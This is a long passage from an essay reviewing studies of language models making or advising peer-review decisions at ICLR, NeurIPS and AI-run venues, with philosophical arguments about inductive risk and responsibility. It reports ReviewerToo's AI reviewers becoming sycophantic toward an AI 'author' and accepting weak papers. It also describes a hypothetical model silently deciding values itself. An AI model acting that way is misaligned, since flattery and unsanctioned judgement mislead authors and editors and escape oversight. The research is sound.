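Precision is the share of the papers the model accepted that ICLR also accepted, which was 44 out of 44, or 100%. Recall is the share of the papers ICLR accepted that the model also accepted, which was 44 out of 107, or 41%. A program that rejected all 230 papers would have had a recall of zero but still agreed with ICLR 53% of the time.

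GPT-4o's perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because it read the reviews that ICLR's chairs had used, and the scores in those reviews predict ICLR's decisions well. In the 2024 and 2025 records, one extra point in a paper's average score multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28. Picking the 44 papers with the highest scores might have given much the same result.

GPT-4o's recall may be low because it set too high a threshold for acceptance. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it lacked context about the scale, where an 8 officially means "accept" but reviewers treat it as high praise. When GPT-4o wrote reviews itself, it was much more generous and gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. A conference could fix the number of acceptances in advance, but the test does not show which papers GPT-4o would have added to the 44 it accepted.

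Human chairs who used AI, by contrast, leaned toward acceptance. Software that detects words typical of language models flagged about 49% of ICLR's 2025 meta-reviews as AI-assisted. Among papers in the same research area with the same average score and spread of scores, those with flagged meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. If a paper without a flagged meta-review had a 50% chance of acceptance, a similar paper with one would have a 55% chance.

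If these chairs used models as strict as GPT-4o, they were evidently not just copying the models' verdicts. The difference also doesn't prove that AI made them lenient. Sharma and colleagues point out that chairs may use AI mainly for acceptances, which are easier to write, or that lenient chairs may use it more.

### A committee of AI reviewers

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, replaced the whole committee with copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each reviewer had a different emphasis, such as formal arguments for the "theorist" and experiments for the "empiricist". Another copy acted as meta-reviewer, checking the reviewers' claims against the paper and deciding whether to accept it.

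On 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025, the three strongest AI reviewers each matched the conference's decision about 70% of the time. A majority vote of all the AI reviewers matched it 75.1% of the time, and the AI meta-reviewer 81.8%. The meta-reviewer therefore did more than count votes, even though one model produced all the opinions.

The average human reviewer matched the final decision 83.9% of the time, though that reviewer's opinion had helped to produce it. The sample was easier to judge than a normal batch of submissions because it included every paper ICLR had chosen for a talk or other special attention and counted 500 withdrawn papers as rejections. Rejecting every paper would have matched about 55% of the decisions.

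The AI reviewers did worse after reading replies from an AI "author". The theorist's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 71.9 to 63.6 out of 100, and the other two leading reviewers' scores also fell. The reviewers accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them.

Reviewers should sometimes change a verdict after authors reply, because real authors can supply missing results. The AI author could clear up misunderstandings, but otherwise it could only offer to add experiments or release code. Such an offer is a poor reason to accept a paper that still lacks evidence.

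### Newer models

In August 2026, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. ICLR had chosen 100 for talks, accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The three groups covered similar topics, and the models could not search the web.

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The median scores for accepted and rejected papers were 6 and 4 from both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 from Gemini. None of the models scored talks significantly higher than posters, but the human reviewers did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

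These are scores, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off. A conference that accepted every paper scoring 6 or higher would accept at least half of the rejected papers if it used Gemini, and fewer than half if it used either of the other models. The conference's standards would therefore change if it switched models but kept the same cut-off.

In Xie and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 agreed with ICLR's accept and reject decisions 80% of the time when given only the paper. Agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary batch of submissions, because the test left out papers with middling scores.

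### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are by having two committees judge the same papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the 2014 conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, where the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

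This disagreement between committees limits how often even a perfect judge could agree with a conference. Suppose every paper has a correct verdict, and each committee gets it wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of the other. The committees disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 23% of papers, *e* is about 0.13, so a perfect judge would agree with either committee on only about 87% of papers.

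In practice, committees make fewer mistakes on obvious papers than on borderline ones, which lowers the limit. In the extreme case, both committees judge 54% of the papers correctly and each toss a coin for the other 46%. They would disagree on half of the coin tosses, which is again 23% of all papers, and a perfect judge would agree with each committee on only 77%. The limit at NeurIPS in 2021 was therefore probably between 77% and 87%. It was even lower if both committees sometimes made the same mistake, which this kind of experiment cannot detect.

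ReviewerToo's 81.8% falls within that range, but this does not mean it judges papers almost perfectly, because its sample had more clear-cut papers, which should raise the limit. A model can also exceed the limit without judging well if it learns to predict a committee's mistakes as well as its sound decisions. GPT-4o could have done this because it read the committee's reviews.

A useless rule can also agree with human decisions often. The 2021 committees accepted about 23% of the papers, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 77% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But it would have accepted none of the papers that a committee accepted, whereas a second committee would have accepted about half of them.

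The models' failure to separate talks from posters looks less serious given how little human committees agree on which papers to highlight. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Human scores at ICLR separated talks from posters better than the models did, partly because the chairs had used those scores to choose the talks.

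### Looking for a better yardstick

Another test is whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that writes and reviews papers, reports good results on an early version of this test. For ICLR 2022 papers, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14.

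That comparison favours GPT-4o, because an average is less noisy than a single score. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's score should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.21. By that standard, GPT-4o did slightly worse than another human would have. The Alignment journal cites a newer comparison by Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with one another. Each comparison covered at most about 45 papers, however.

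*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) questions whether human judgement should be the benchmark. In its test of ten human-written papers, the system's reviewer rejected nine, including all four that human reviewers had accepted, and accepted one that they had rejected. It agreed with the humans half the time, but its precision and recall for acceptance were both zero. Ten papers are too few to estimate how good the system is, but they show that the agreement rate alone can be uninformative.

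Some papers may have no correct verdict to agree with. Beygelzimer and colleagues took papers on which two committees had disagreed and showed chairs the other committee's reviews. The chairs said in 48% of responses that the paper could have been accepted or rejected, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marks, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

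Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to receive fewer citations, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the most influential ones.

Researchers could also judge an AI's decisions by later results, such as citations, although these reflect how fashionable a topic is as well as how good the work is. A greater difficulty is that a model tested on old papers may have learned during training which ones became famous. A fair test would need papers published after the model was trained, and the model would be obsolete by the time their influence was clear.

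### Venues that let AI decide

A few venues have gone ahead without such evidence. At Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the human organisers adopted NeurIPS's reviewing criteria and adjusted the instructions until the models' scores tracked human scores on earlier ICLR papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48 of them.

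At the Agents4Science conference, AI scores alone eliminated 174 papers. The conference's website offered authors no chance to reply or revise, only an email address for the organisers. It made every review public and invited readers to point out mistakes. But the human experts reviewed only papers above the cut-off, so their reviews cannot show how many good papers the models rejected.

The models also differed in how generously they scored papers. GPT-5's average score was 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. If GPT-5 and Claude both gave a paper a 3, a 6 from Gemini could still let it pass. Across the 79 papers, Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5.

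aiXiv, an open platform for papers and research proposals by people or AI systems, lets a panel of models make the first decision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, who built it, set the standard for papers just below that of a typical workshop. Five models vote, and three votes are enough for provisional acceptance and publication. A paper can gain full acceptance later, once enough outside reviewers, human or AI, have assessed it. Rejected authors can revise and resubmit, but Zhang and colleagues describe no appeal to a person.

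They tested the panel on ten AI-written papers, before and after an AI system had revised them in response to an AI review. The panel accepted one of the original papers and seven of the revised ones. Its members voted very differently on the revised papers:

| Model | Revised papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 10 |
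| DeepSeek V3 | 10 of 10 |

Claude rejected every paper and DeepSeek accepted every paper, so the outcome depended on the other three models, and a paper needed two of their votes. Gemini voted for only two papers, so at least five of the seven acceptances needed votes from both OpenAI models. No human judged whether the revisions had improved the science or only made the papers more appealing to models. According to Library Learning Space (2025), aiXiv still had only a few dozen papers and proposals in December 2025.

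*Mirror*, a journal run by the Machine Institute, goes furthest in automation. It describes itself, in a passage quoted in the Living Library's *Mirror* notice, as a "fully automated journal" in which language models study how language models work. It welcomes rigorous research even if the findings are incremental, because future AI systems can read far more papers than people can. The description omits how the journal chooses papers and whom an author could appeal to. The Alignment journal's developers, who came across *Mirror* while planning their journal, asked whether anyone else got value from it.

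*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform that puts less emphasis on a single verdict. It shows AI reviews alongside readers' comments and lets authors keep revising. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* proposes a venue for AI-generated papers that would charge a small fee and accept or reject each paper within minutes. Acceptance would mean only that a paper met the most basic requirements, which an AI system has a reasonable chance of judging correctly.

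### Better than the existing process

Supporters of AI decisions can reply that a journal has to choose between imperfect processes, and that the human one is slow and erratic. King and Worthington list its failings, including low agreement between reviewers, bias related to authors' characteristics, long delays and failure to detect major errors. A paper by Turner and his colleagues on using AI in peer review was delayed for more than six months, although they returned their revision within a week. If AI makes fewer mistakes and takes a day, insisting on human decisions harms authors and readers.

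It would be unreasonable to reject an AI system for inconsistency while relying on committees that would reverse half of each other's acceptances. But the argument needs evidence that the AI's decisions are better, and the experiments so far show at most that they are similar. King and Worthington's comparison shows that AI can write better reviews, not that it can make better decisions.

The value of an AI decision also depends on the alternative. A paper on aiXiv might otherwise get no review, since many journals refuse AI-written work, and preprint servers, which post papers before review, check them only lightly. Even a crude AI decision could help its readers. A leading conference could give its human chairs better AI reviews, so an AI that decided alone would have to do better than chairs with those reviews as well as the present system.

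The present system is not purely human either. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about journals under pressure from rising submissions, describes "shadow AI", the undisclosed use of AI tools by reviewers and editors. Replacing this with openly declared AI decisions might let authors know what had judged their work, but journals can also require disclosure without giving up human decisions.

### The same mistake on every paper

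Even an AI with a lower error rate than human editors could do more damage if it wrongly rejected the same papers every time. An author who submits to three venues that use the same model may get only one real chance. With a 13% chance of wrongful rejection at each venue, all three would reject a sound paper about 0.2% of the time if they judged independently, but 13% of the time if they always made the same mistake.

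Human committees share fashions and prejudices, so their decisions aren't fully independent, and a model may judge the same paper differently on different occasions. Still, for many conference authors, submitting a paper elsewhere is the closest thing to an appeal, and it often works. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

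A repeated mistake can also exclude a whole kind of research. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the models complained about missing comparisons with existing methods more often than human reviewers did. Such complaints are often fair, but a model that always treated them as decisive could keep rejecting papers on problems that have no comparable methods. Cortes and Lawrence argue more generally that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be better than consistency, because it keeps one type of paper from being rejected every time.

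Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In December 2026, Newsroom America reported that nine AI systems, after reading reviews by other AI systems, had unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. The rejection does not prove them wrong, since the second NeurIPS committee in 2021 would also have accepted some of the papers that the first rejected. But nine verdicts based on the same AI reviews are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

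Repeated mistakes are at least easier to find and correct. A journal could change one feature of a paper, run the model again and see whether the verdict changed. If it found a bias, it could correct the model and reconsider every paper affected, whereas nobody can reconvene hundreds of human committees. But someone has to look at the papers the model rejected to find such mistakes. Agents4Science could have learned much more about its AI reviewers by sending its human experts a random sample of the 174 papers below the cut-off.

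## Judgement that depends on context, values and uncertainty

Even if an AI system made fewer mistakes than human editors, and a person or body was prepared to take the blame for the rest, there would still be two arguments for leaving the decision to a human. One is that editors know things about their field, readers and reviewers that nobody has written down. The other is that evidence alone cannot settle whether to publish a paper, because someone has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

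### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Most people recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and summed it up as "we know more than we can tell". *If You Can't Teach AI Your Research Judgment*, a newsletter for academics from Rising Researcher Academy, applies the remark to researchers who feel that a paper is too self-satisfied in tone. It links this feeling to work by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who treat expert intuition as recognising patterns stored in memory.

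In the lung disease example, a reviewer suspected that scans of the same patients appeared in both the training data and the test data. A handling editor who once worked with the hospital that supplied the scans might know that it usually scans each patient twice, which makes the objection more plausible. The editor might also know that this reviewer is harsh on everybody. Neither fact is in the paper or the reviews. The Scholarly Kitchen's *A Friendly Debate* (2026) describes similar knowledge among librarians and experienced researchers, who have learned over years how a field has shifted and what matters to a particular community. The debaters doubt that a prompt could reproduce this knowledge.

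The neuroscientist Giorgio Gilestro gave other examples in *Nature* in December 2025. In a passage that the researcher Tournier quoted online, Gilestro points out that specialists know which experiments are feasible on a realistic budget, which protocols are unreliable and which new methods are about to replace older ones. A language model has only the literature, in which authors sometimes exaggerate.

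*What AI Can't Learn About Peer Review… Because Nobody Can Explain It*, a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen (November 2026), raises the question of what a field might lose by automating a task before anyone fully understands the expertise behind it. According to a notice of the post by the French library service LaLIST, *Ce que l'IA ne peut pas apprendre sur le peer review* (2026), the harder question is which parts of peer review are human. This makes a replacement hard to test, because a journal cannot check whether a program has an ability that nobody has identified. But prejudice can also feel like knowledge that one cannot explain, so an editor who cannot give reasons may not have good ones.

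### Learning an editor's taste from examples

People often learn tacit skills from examples, and models can do the same. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this on articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. A model then guessed which of four journal tiers had published the article, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

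For management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members did the same guessing task. When their votes produced a clear winner, it was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading general-purpose models, given instructions based on experts' criteria, averaged 31.1%. Three small models that Gong and colleagues trained on about 4,500 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, scored between 57.5% and 59.2%.

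The general models were given the experts' written criteria but did little better than chance, while much smaller models did well from examples alone. A model trained to reason scored 40.3%, which was worse than models that learned from examples. Gong and colleagues conclude that publication records preserve "collective tacit knowledge", which no single editor could fully state. A study described in the newsletter Scalene also suggests that written instructions are a poor way to pass on this kind of judgement. When researchers gave AI reviewers files of instructions, the reviewers' strengths and weaknesses shifted but did not even out, and the points that only humans raised still depended on judgement and context.

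This is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot learn what editors cannot explain, but weaker evidence that AI could do the editor's job. The models never saw the articles' methods or results, so they learned which ideas suit prestigious journals rather than which papers are sound. The test included only published articles, so it had no papers that every journal had rejected. An editor who correctly believes that top journals overrate a fashionable theory would score badly for acting on that belief. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a proxy for how a field judges work, not as a measure of the work's true quality.

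The results also cast doubt on human intuition. An expert's career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict how accurately they guessed. The experts were no better than anyone else at knowing when to trust their own judgement, although they had only a pitch to read, far less than an editor normally has.

### Context that an editor can pass on

Much of the knowledge that AI systems lack can be written down. For each submission, AAAI's AI reviewer received only the paper, but a journal could also give a program its past decisions, its reviewers' records and a description of its readers. A reviewer's harshness is easy to calculate from old scores. The editor could tell the program about the hospital's habits, or the program could prompt the editor for this information.

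It is hard for an editor to know what to tell the program. The hospital's habits matter only because one reviewer raised a particular objection, and until then the editor has no reason to mention them. An editor who reads the objection will probably remember the hospital without trying. A program can prompt the editor for relevant information, but the editor then has to read the objection to answer, which is part of the work the program was supposed to save.

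Editors should keep some knowledge out of a publisher's database, such as a colleague's confidential remark that a laboratory cannot repeat its own results. It is also unclear whether an editor should act on such a remark, since the authors would have no chance to reply. Authors might therefore be glad to see human editors lose this part of the advantage they get from their contacts.

Even complete records cannot settle whether a journal should change what it publishes. For example, a journal that has always published laboratory studies may receive its first good paper based on interviews with patients. Its past decisions show what earlier editors wanted, but not whether the journal should now change. The editor doesn't know some fact the program lacks that would answer this, so somebody has to decide.

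### Work that breaks a field's assumptions

Gilestro is mainly concerned about papers of this kind. According to Academica's *AI-powered reviewing tools like LLMs must first be reviewed themselves*, he sees two purposes in peer review, validating routine work and recognising the rare discovery that challenges an established framework. He thinks people can do both, and hopes algorithms will take over the technical checks and leave people to judge what matters. According to Scalene's (2025) summary, he argues that AI reviews tend towards the average and may miss recent developments. Laura Dormer, editor of the journal *Learned Publishing*, makes a similar distinction in Editage's *Peer Review in the Age of AI* (2026). She finds AI good at comparing a submission with earlier work but less helpful on what the work might lead to.

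This may be because a model trained on past decisions learns to favour papers that resemble past successes, and a paper that rejects a field's assumptions may resemble none of them. Gong and colleagues' results show a milder form of the problem. A model they trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The version trained on older articles also placed about 50% too many articles in the top tier, which they attribute to rising standards.

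Retraining corrects this drift, but only after editors have made new decisions for the model to learn from. If the model had made those decisions itself, retraining would teach it to repeat its own judgements.

Human reviewers have a poor record with unorthodox work, though. King and Worthington cite research on both AI's failure to reward novelty and human reviewers' resistance to findings that contradict accepted views. Nobody has compared the two on papers that later overturned a field, and such papers are so rare that a fair test would be hard to run. Gilestro may be right that people are better at spotting them, but so far this is an informed opinion.

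Novelty also has a factual part and a part that depends on values, as Na and Kim's labels for review comments reflect. A program that searches the literature may establish faster than an editor can whether someone has already published a method. Deciding whether a new result deserves attention requires a value judgement, because a result can be new but trivial.

### How sure an editor has to be

The second argument for a human decision comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a responsible person would demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that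 a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It means the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. One can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the evidence does not show how bad each mistake would be.

A simple rule captures the problem for an editor. Let *p* be the probability that a paper's main claim is sound, *B* the benefit of publishing the paper if it is, and *C* the cost of publishing it if it is not. Both are measured against rejecting the paper, which counts as zero. On average, publishing is worth

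*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

The editor should publish if this is more than zero, which means that *p*(*B* + *C*) must be greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose a paper has a 70% chance of being sound. At a journal where publishing an unsound paper does as much harm (*C*) as publishing a sound one does good (*B*), the threshold for publishing is 0.5, so the editor should publish. At a clinical journal, where readers may change how they treat patients because of the paper, *C* might be four times *B*. The threshold is then 0.8, and the editor should reject the same paper on the same evidence.

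Editors can also ask for more work before they decide. If a further check would settle whether the claim is sound, the journal could publish only in the 70% of cases where it is, for an average value of 0.7*B* before subtracting the effort of the check. The first journal would gain 0.4*B* by publishing at once, so the check is worth at most 0.3*B* to it. The clinical journal would otherwise reject the paper and gain nothing, so the check is worth up to 0.7*B* to it. Two editors who agree completely about a paper's weaknesses can therefore reasonably make different demands of its authors.

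### Leaving the values to people and the odds to AI

The rule seems to suggest that people could set *B* and *C* while an AI system estimates *p*. Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour for human scientists in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. They should instead report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

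His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs more certainty than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist instead tells both how probable it is that the vaccine is free of active virus, each can apply their own threshold.

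Even if Jeffrey is right, editors still have to judge the consequences of a wrong decision, because publishing a paper is an action, like giving the vaccine. His argument does support using AI to advise editors by supplying probabilities. It also shows a weakness in having a single threshold, since a journal's readers may include both the doctor and the vet. A platform that posted every paper with an estimate of its soundness could let readers set their own thresholds, but a journal that selects papers has to choose one for them.

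Rudner anticipated the idea that scientists need only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.7, and so must again decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties and bore little resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

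Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's version but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because they must report their results in a particular form. A program faces a similar problem if it has to label each paper "sound", "doubtful" or "unsound", because someone must choose which label it gives to papers that fall between two. Hicks (2020), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also defends the argument against a critic who rejects it for risk assessment.

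Rudner's objection matters in practice for a journal. A program can print "0.7" without accepting anything, but someone has to decide whether to rely on the number. Gong and colleagues compared models' stated confidence in their guesses about journal tiers with how often the guesses were right. The average gap was about 9 percentage points for one of the models they trained and 63 for GPT-5.5, which was severely overconfident. An editor who put GPT-5.5's figures into the rule would have treated guesses as near certainties. The gap an editor should tolerate depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

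### When the costs vary or conflict

The consequences of error differ from paper to paper, even within one journal. A clinical journal may publish both a drug trial that doctors will act on next week and a survey of waiting times. If it requires every paper to have at least the 80% chance of being sound that it requires of the trial, it will reject a survey with a 70% chance, although a mistake in the survey might do little harm.

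An AI system could help to judge how bad it would be to wrongly accept or reject each paper, because that depends partly on facts. It could estimate how many doctors would change a treatment, how quickly other researchers would notice an error and whether another journal would publish the paper anyway. But it would still need a judgement about how many patients would have to miss a good treatment for that to be as bad as one patient receiving a harmful one.

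People give different answers to such questions. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A study that finds a danger where there is none may lead to needless and costly regulation of industry, while one that misses a real danger may leave the public exposed. A stricter statistical test reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. A larger study could reduce both errors, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

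Suppose one member of an editorial board thinks *C* equals *B* and another thinks it is four times *B*. Their thresholds are then 0.5 and 0.8. They agree to publish a paper at 0.9 and reject one at 0.4, and a program could usefully show them this. They disagree about a paper at 0.7, and averaging does not settle the matter because the decision depends on what they average. If they average their values of *C*, the result is 2.5 times *B*, which gives a threshold of 0.71, and they reject the paper. If they average their thresholds, the result is 0.65 and they publish it. A program can do either calculation, but someone has to decide which compromise is fair.

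*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that an automated check is no longer a neutral diagnostic once a journal builds it into peer review, because it then affects what gets published. The post therefore recommends stating the assumptions behind each check, so that the research community can debate which risks it will accept. Software could make this easier, since researchers can criticise a written threshold more readily than an editor's private sense of caution. Rudner would probably have approved, because he thought that scientists who made such value decisions unconsciously left part of their method out of control.

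### Values inside the probability

Separating *p* from *B* and *C* also assumes that someone can estimate *p* without making value judgements, which Douglas gives good reason to doubt. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxins for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time.

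Many slides were borderline, and any rule for classifying doubtful growths risked either missing some cancers or reporting cancers that were not there. Regulators used the study to set limits on dioxins, and the 1990 reading led Maine to relax its limit. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally keep these consequences from influencing the count, but pathologists could recognise other damage in the livers of rats on higher doses. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error would be worse before there was any probability to report.

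This is also her answer to Jeffrey. By the time scientists report a probability, they have already made choices that the people who receive it cannot see or undo.

An AI system that estimates whether a paper is sound makes similar choices. It has to decide whether a partly described method counts as a flaw, and whether a claim that holds for most patients is sound. Suppose its designers worried about harm to patients and had it count every unclear point against the authors, so that a paper that deserves a score of 0.85 gets 0.75. A clinical journal that set a high threshold of 0.8 because of the same worry will then reject the paper, because the system and the journal have each allowed for the same risk.

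One remedy is to compare the program's estimates with how many papers later prove sound. If about 75% of the papers it rates at 0.75 do, its caution has not distorted the figures. But someone has to determine which papers were sound, and for many claims that means judging borderline evidence again, as the pathologists did. The remedy works best where a clear answer eventually arrives. For a theorem with a computer-checked proof, *p* is close to 1, and the main question left is whether the theorem matters.

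### Considerations that arise only in the case

The study's designers could not easily have planned for the pathologists' difficulty, because it arose after the rats had died. In the mid-1980s, experts drew up new categories for abnormal rat livers to make classification clearer. The seven pathologists who applied them in 1990 still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote, so the new categories had reduced the need for judgement at most a little.

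The same thing can happen to an editor. Suppose that, after further tests, the revised lung disease paper reports that the program had indeed learned to recognise patients and can tell which anonymous scans come from the same person. The program is disappointing as a test for lung disease, but the finding that anonymous scans can identify people may be more important than the original claim. Releasing the program, as journals often ask authors to do, would also put patients' privacy at risk. The journal's figures for *B* and *C* were for a diagnostic test and cover neither the importance of the new finding nor the privacy risk.

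A good language model might detect both, so this is an argument against fixing the values in advance, not that AI is too limited to handle surprises. The model could then either refer the paper to an editor or decide for itself how much privacy is worth. If it refers the paper, people still set the values, provided that the model can identify cases that fall outside its instructions. If it decides for itself, the division of labour has failed, possibly without anyone at the journal realising.

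### What a field should read

Most journals and conferences also have more sound papers than they have room for, or than their readers can attend to, so they have to compare papers, and the comparison depends heavily on importance. Suppose an editor has space for one of two papers, and for each of them *C* equals *B*. The first is a modest result with a 95% chance of being sound and a benefit of 1, so publishing it is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The second is more ambitious and has a 70% chance of being sound. If the editor thinks it is twice as important as the first, publishing it is worth 0.8, and the first paper is the better choice. If the editor thinks it is three times as important, publishing it is worth 1.2, and the second is better. An editor who knew both probabilities exactly would still have to judge how much more important the second paper is.

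Turner reserves this kind of judgement for an accountable person. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official prompt. Authors would use it to get an AI review, then submit the review with a letter about any points they dispute. As Turner describes the scheme, the editor would read these alongside a second AI review from a private prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases and make the decision. Turner would keep the editor because a paper's importance is "a judgment about what a field should read".

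The evidence on whether AI can judge importance is mixed and will change as models improve. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model's verdicts on finance papers helped predict which ones the top three journals would publish, and the useful information came from its judgements of correctness and exposition. Authors at AAAI complained that AI reviews judged significance poorly. But Gong and colleagues' small models predicted a field's preferences better than its editors did. They propose using such models to sort papers and send uncertain ones to people. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) similarly recommends that such systems assist human judgement, not replace it.

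Turner's own wording supports a different claim, that AI should not make this decision regardless of how well it could do so. A pollster who could predict every election perfectly would still not be entitled to cancel the vote. Likewise, predicting what a field's researchers would choose to read does not give a model the right to choose for them. What journals accept also influences what researchers work on next, so the decision partly shapes the field's preferences as well as following them.

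The comparison with voting is flawed because most editors are not elected. A publisher or a society appoints them, and they may favour their friends' topics for years. If a society's members voted to let an AI system choose papers under a policy they had debated and could change, the system might have a better claim to represent the field than an editor appointed by a publisher. The objection is much stronger against a journal that buys a model and adopts whatever standard of importance it has learned, because nobody in the field has chosen the model's values and the journal's editors may not know what they are.

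## Who can answer for a decision

An author who thinks a model has misjudged a paper needs somebody to complain to. Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs from AI and human-computer interaction conferences for *Beyond Detection*. One had received a review that recommended rejecting a paper on family studies. The reviewer thought the paper was about children with ADHD, which it never mentioned. The chair wondered whether an AI system had made this up, but could not be sure.

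Answering for a decision has at least four parts: giving the reasons one acted on, being open to persuasion, correcting the record and facing a penalty. Suppose a journal lets an AI system decide on the lung disease paper, and the system rejects it because of the critic's claim that the training and test data share patients. The authors appeal. They write that the critic quoted a description of an early trial run, and that they split the data by patient for the 94% result, as an appendix explains. They want to know why the system rejected the paper and want the journal to reverse the decision. They lost six months because of the mistake, so they also think somebody should face consequences.

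### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that people hold each other responsible in three ways. An act is attributable to a person if it reflects who they are, so that others can call them generous or cowardly for it. A person is answerable for an act if others can assess the reasons that person takes to justify it. A person is accountable if others can sanction them for violating the basic demands of a relationship. Sanctions can range from expressing resentment to public shaming or worse.

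Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in a paper also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She discusses two of his examples about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary despite her hints, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, Martha discovers George's affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith replies that he is answerable in both, because his conduct in each reflects what he judges important, and that Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs only because they are worse.

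Their disagreement affects what an AI system would need to be capable of to answer for a decision. If Shoemaker is right, a system might be answerable for a rejection without being accountable for it. If Smith is right, the rejection must reflect a judgement that it makes sense to ask the system to justify. She points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because nobody can justify their height. Similarly, an engineer can explain why software refused a file for being too large, but the software has made no judgement to defend. It is harder to say whether a language model makes such a judgement when it compares a critic's objection with a paper.

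### Giving the reasons

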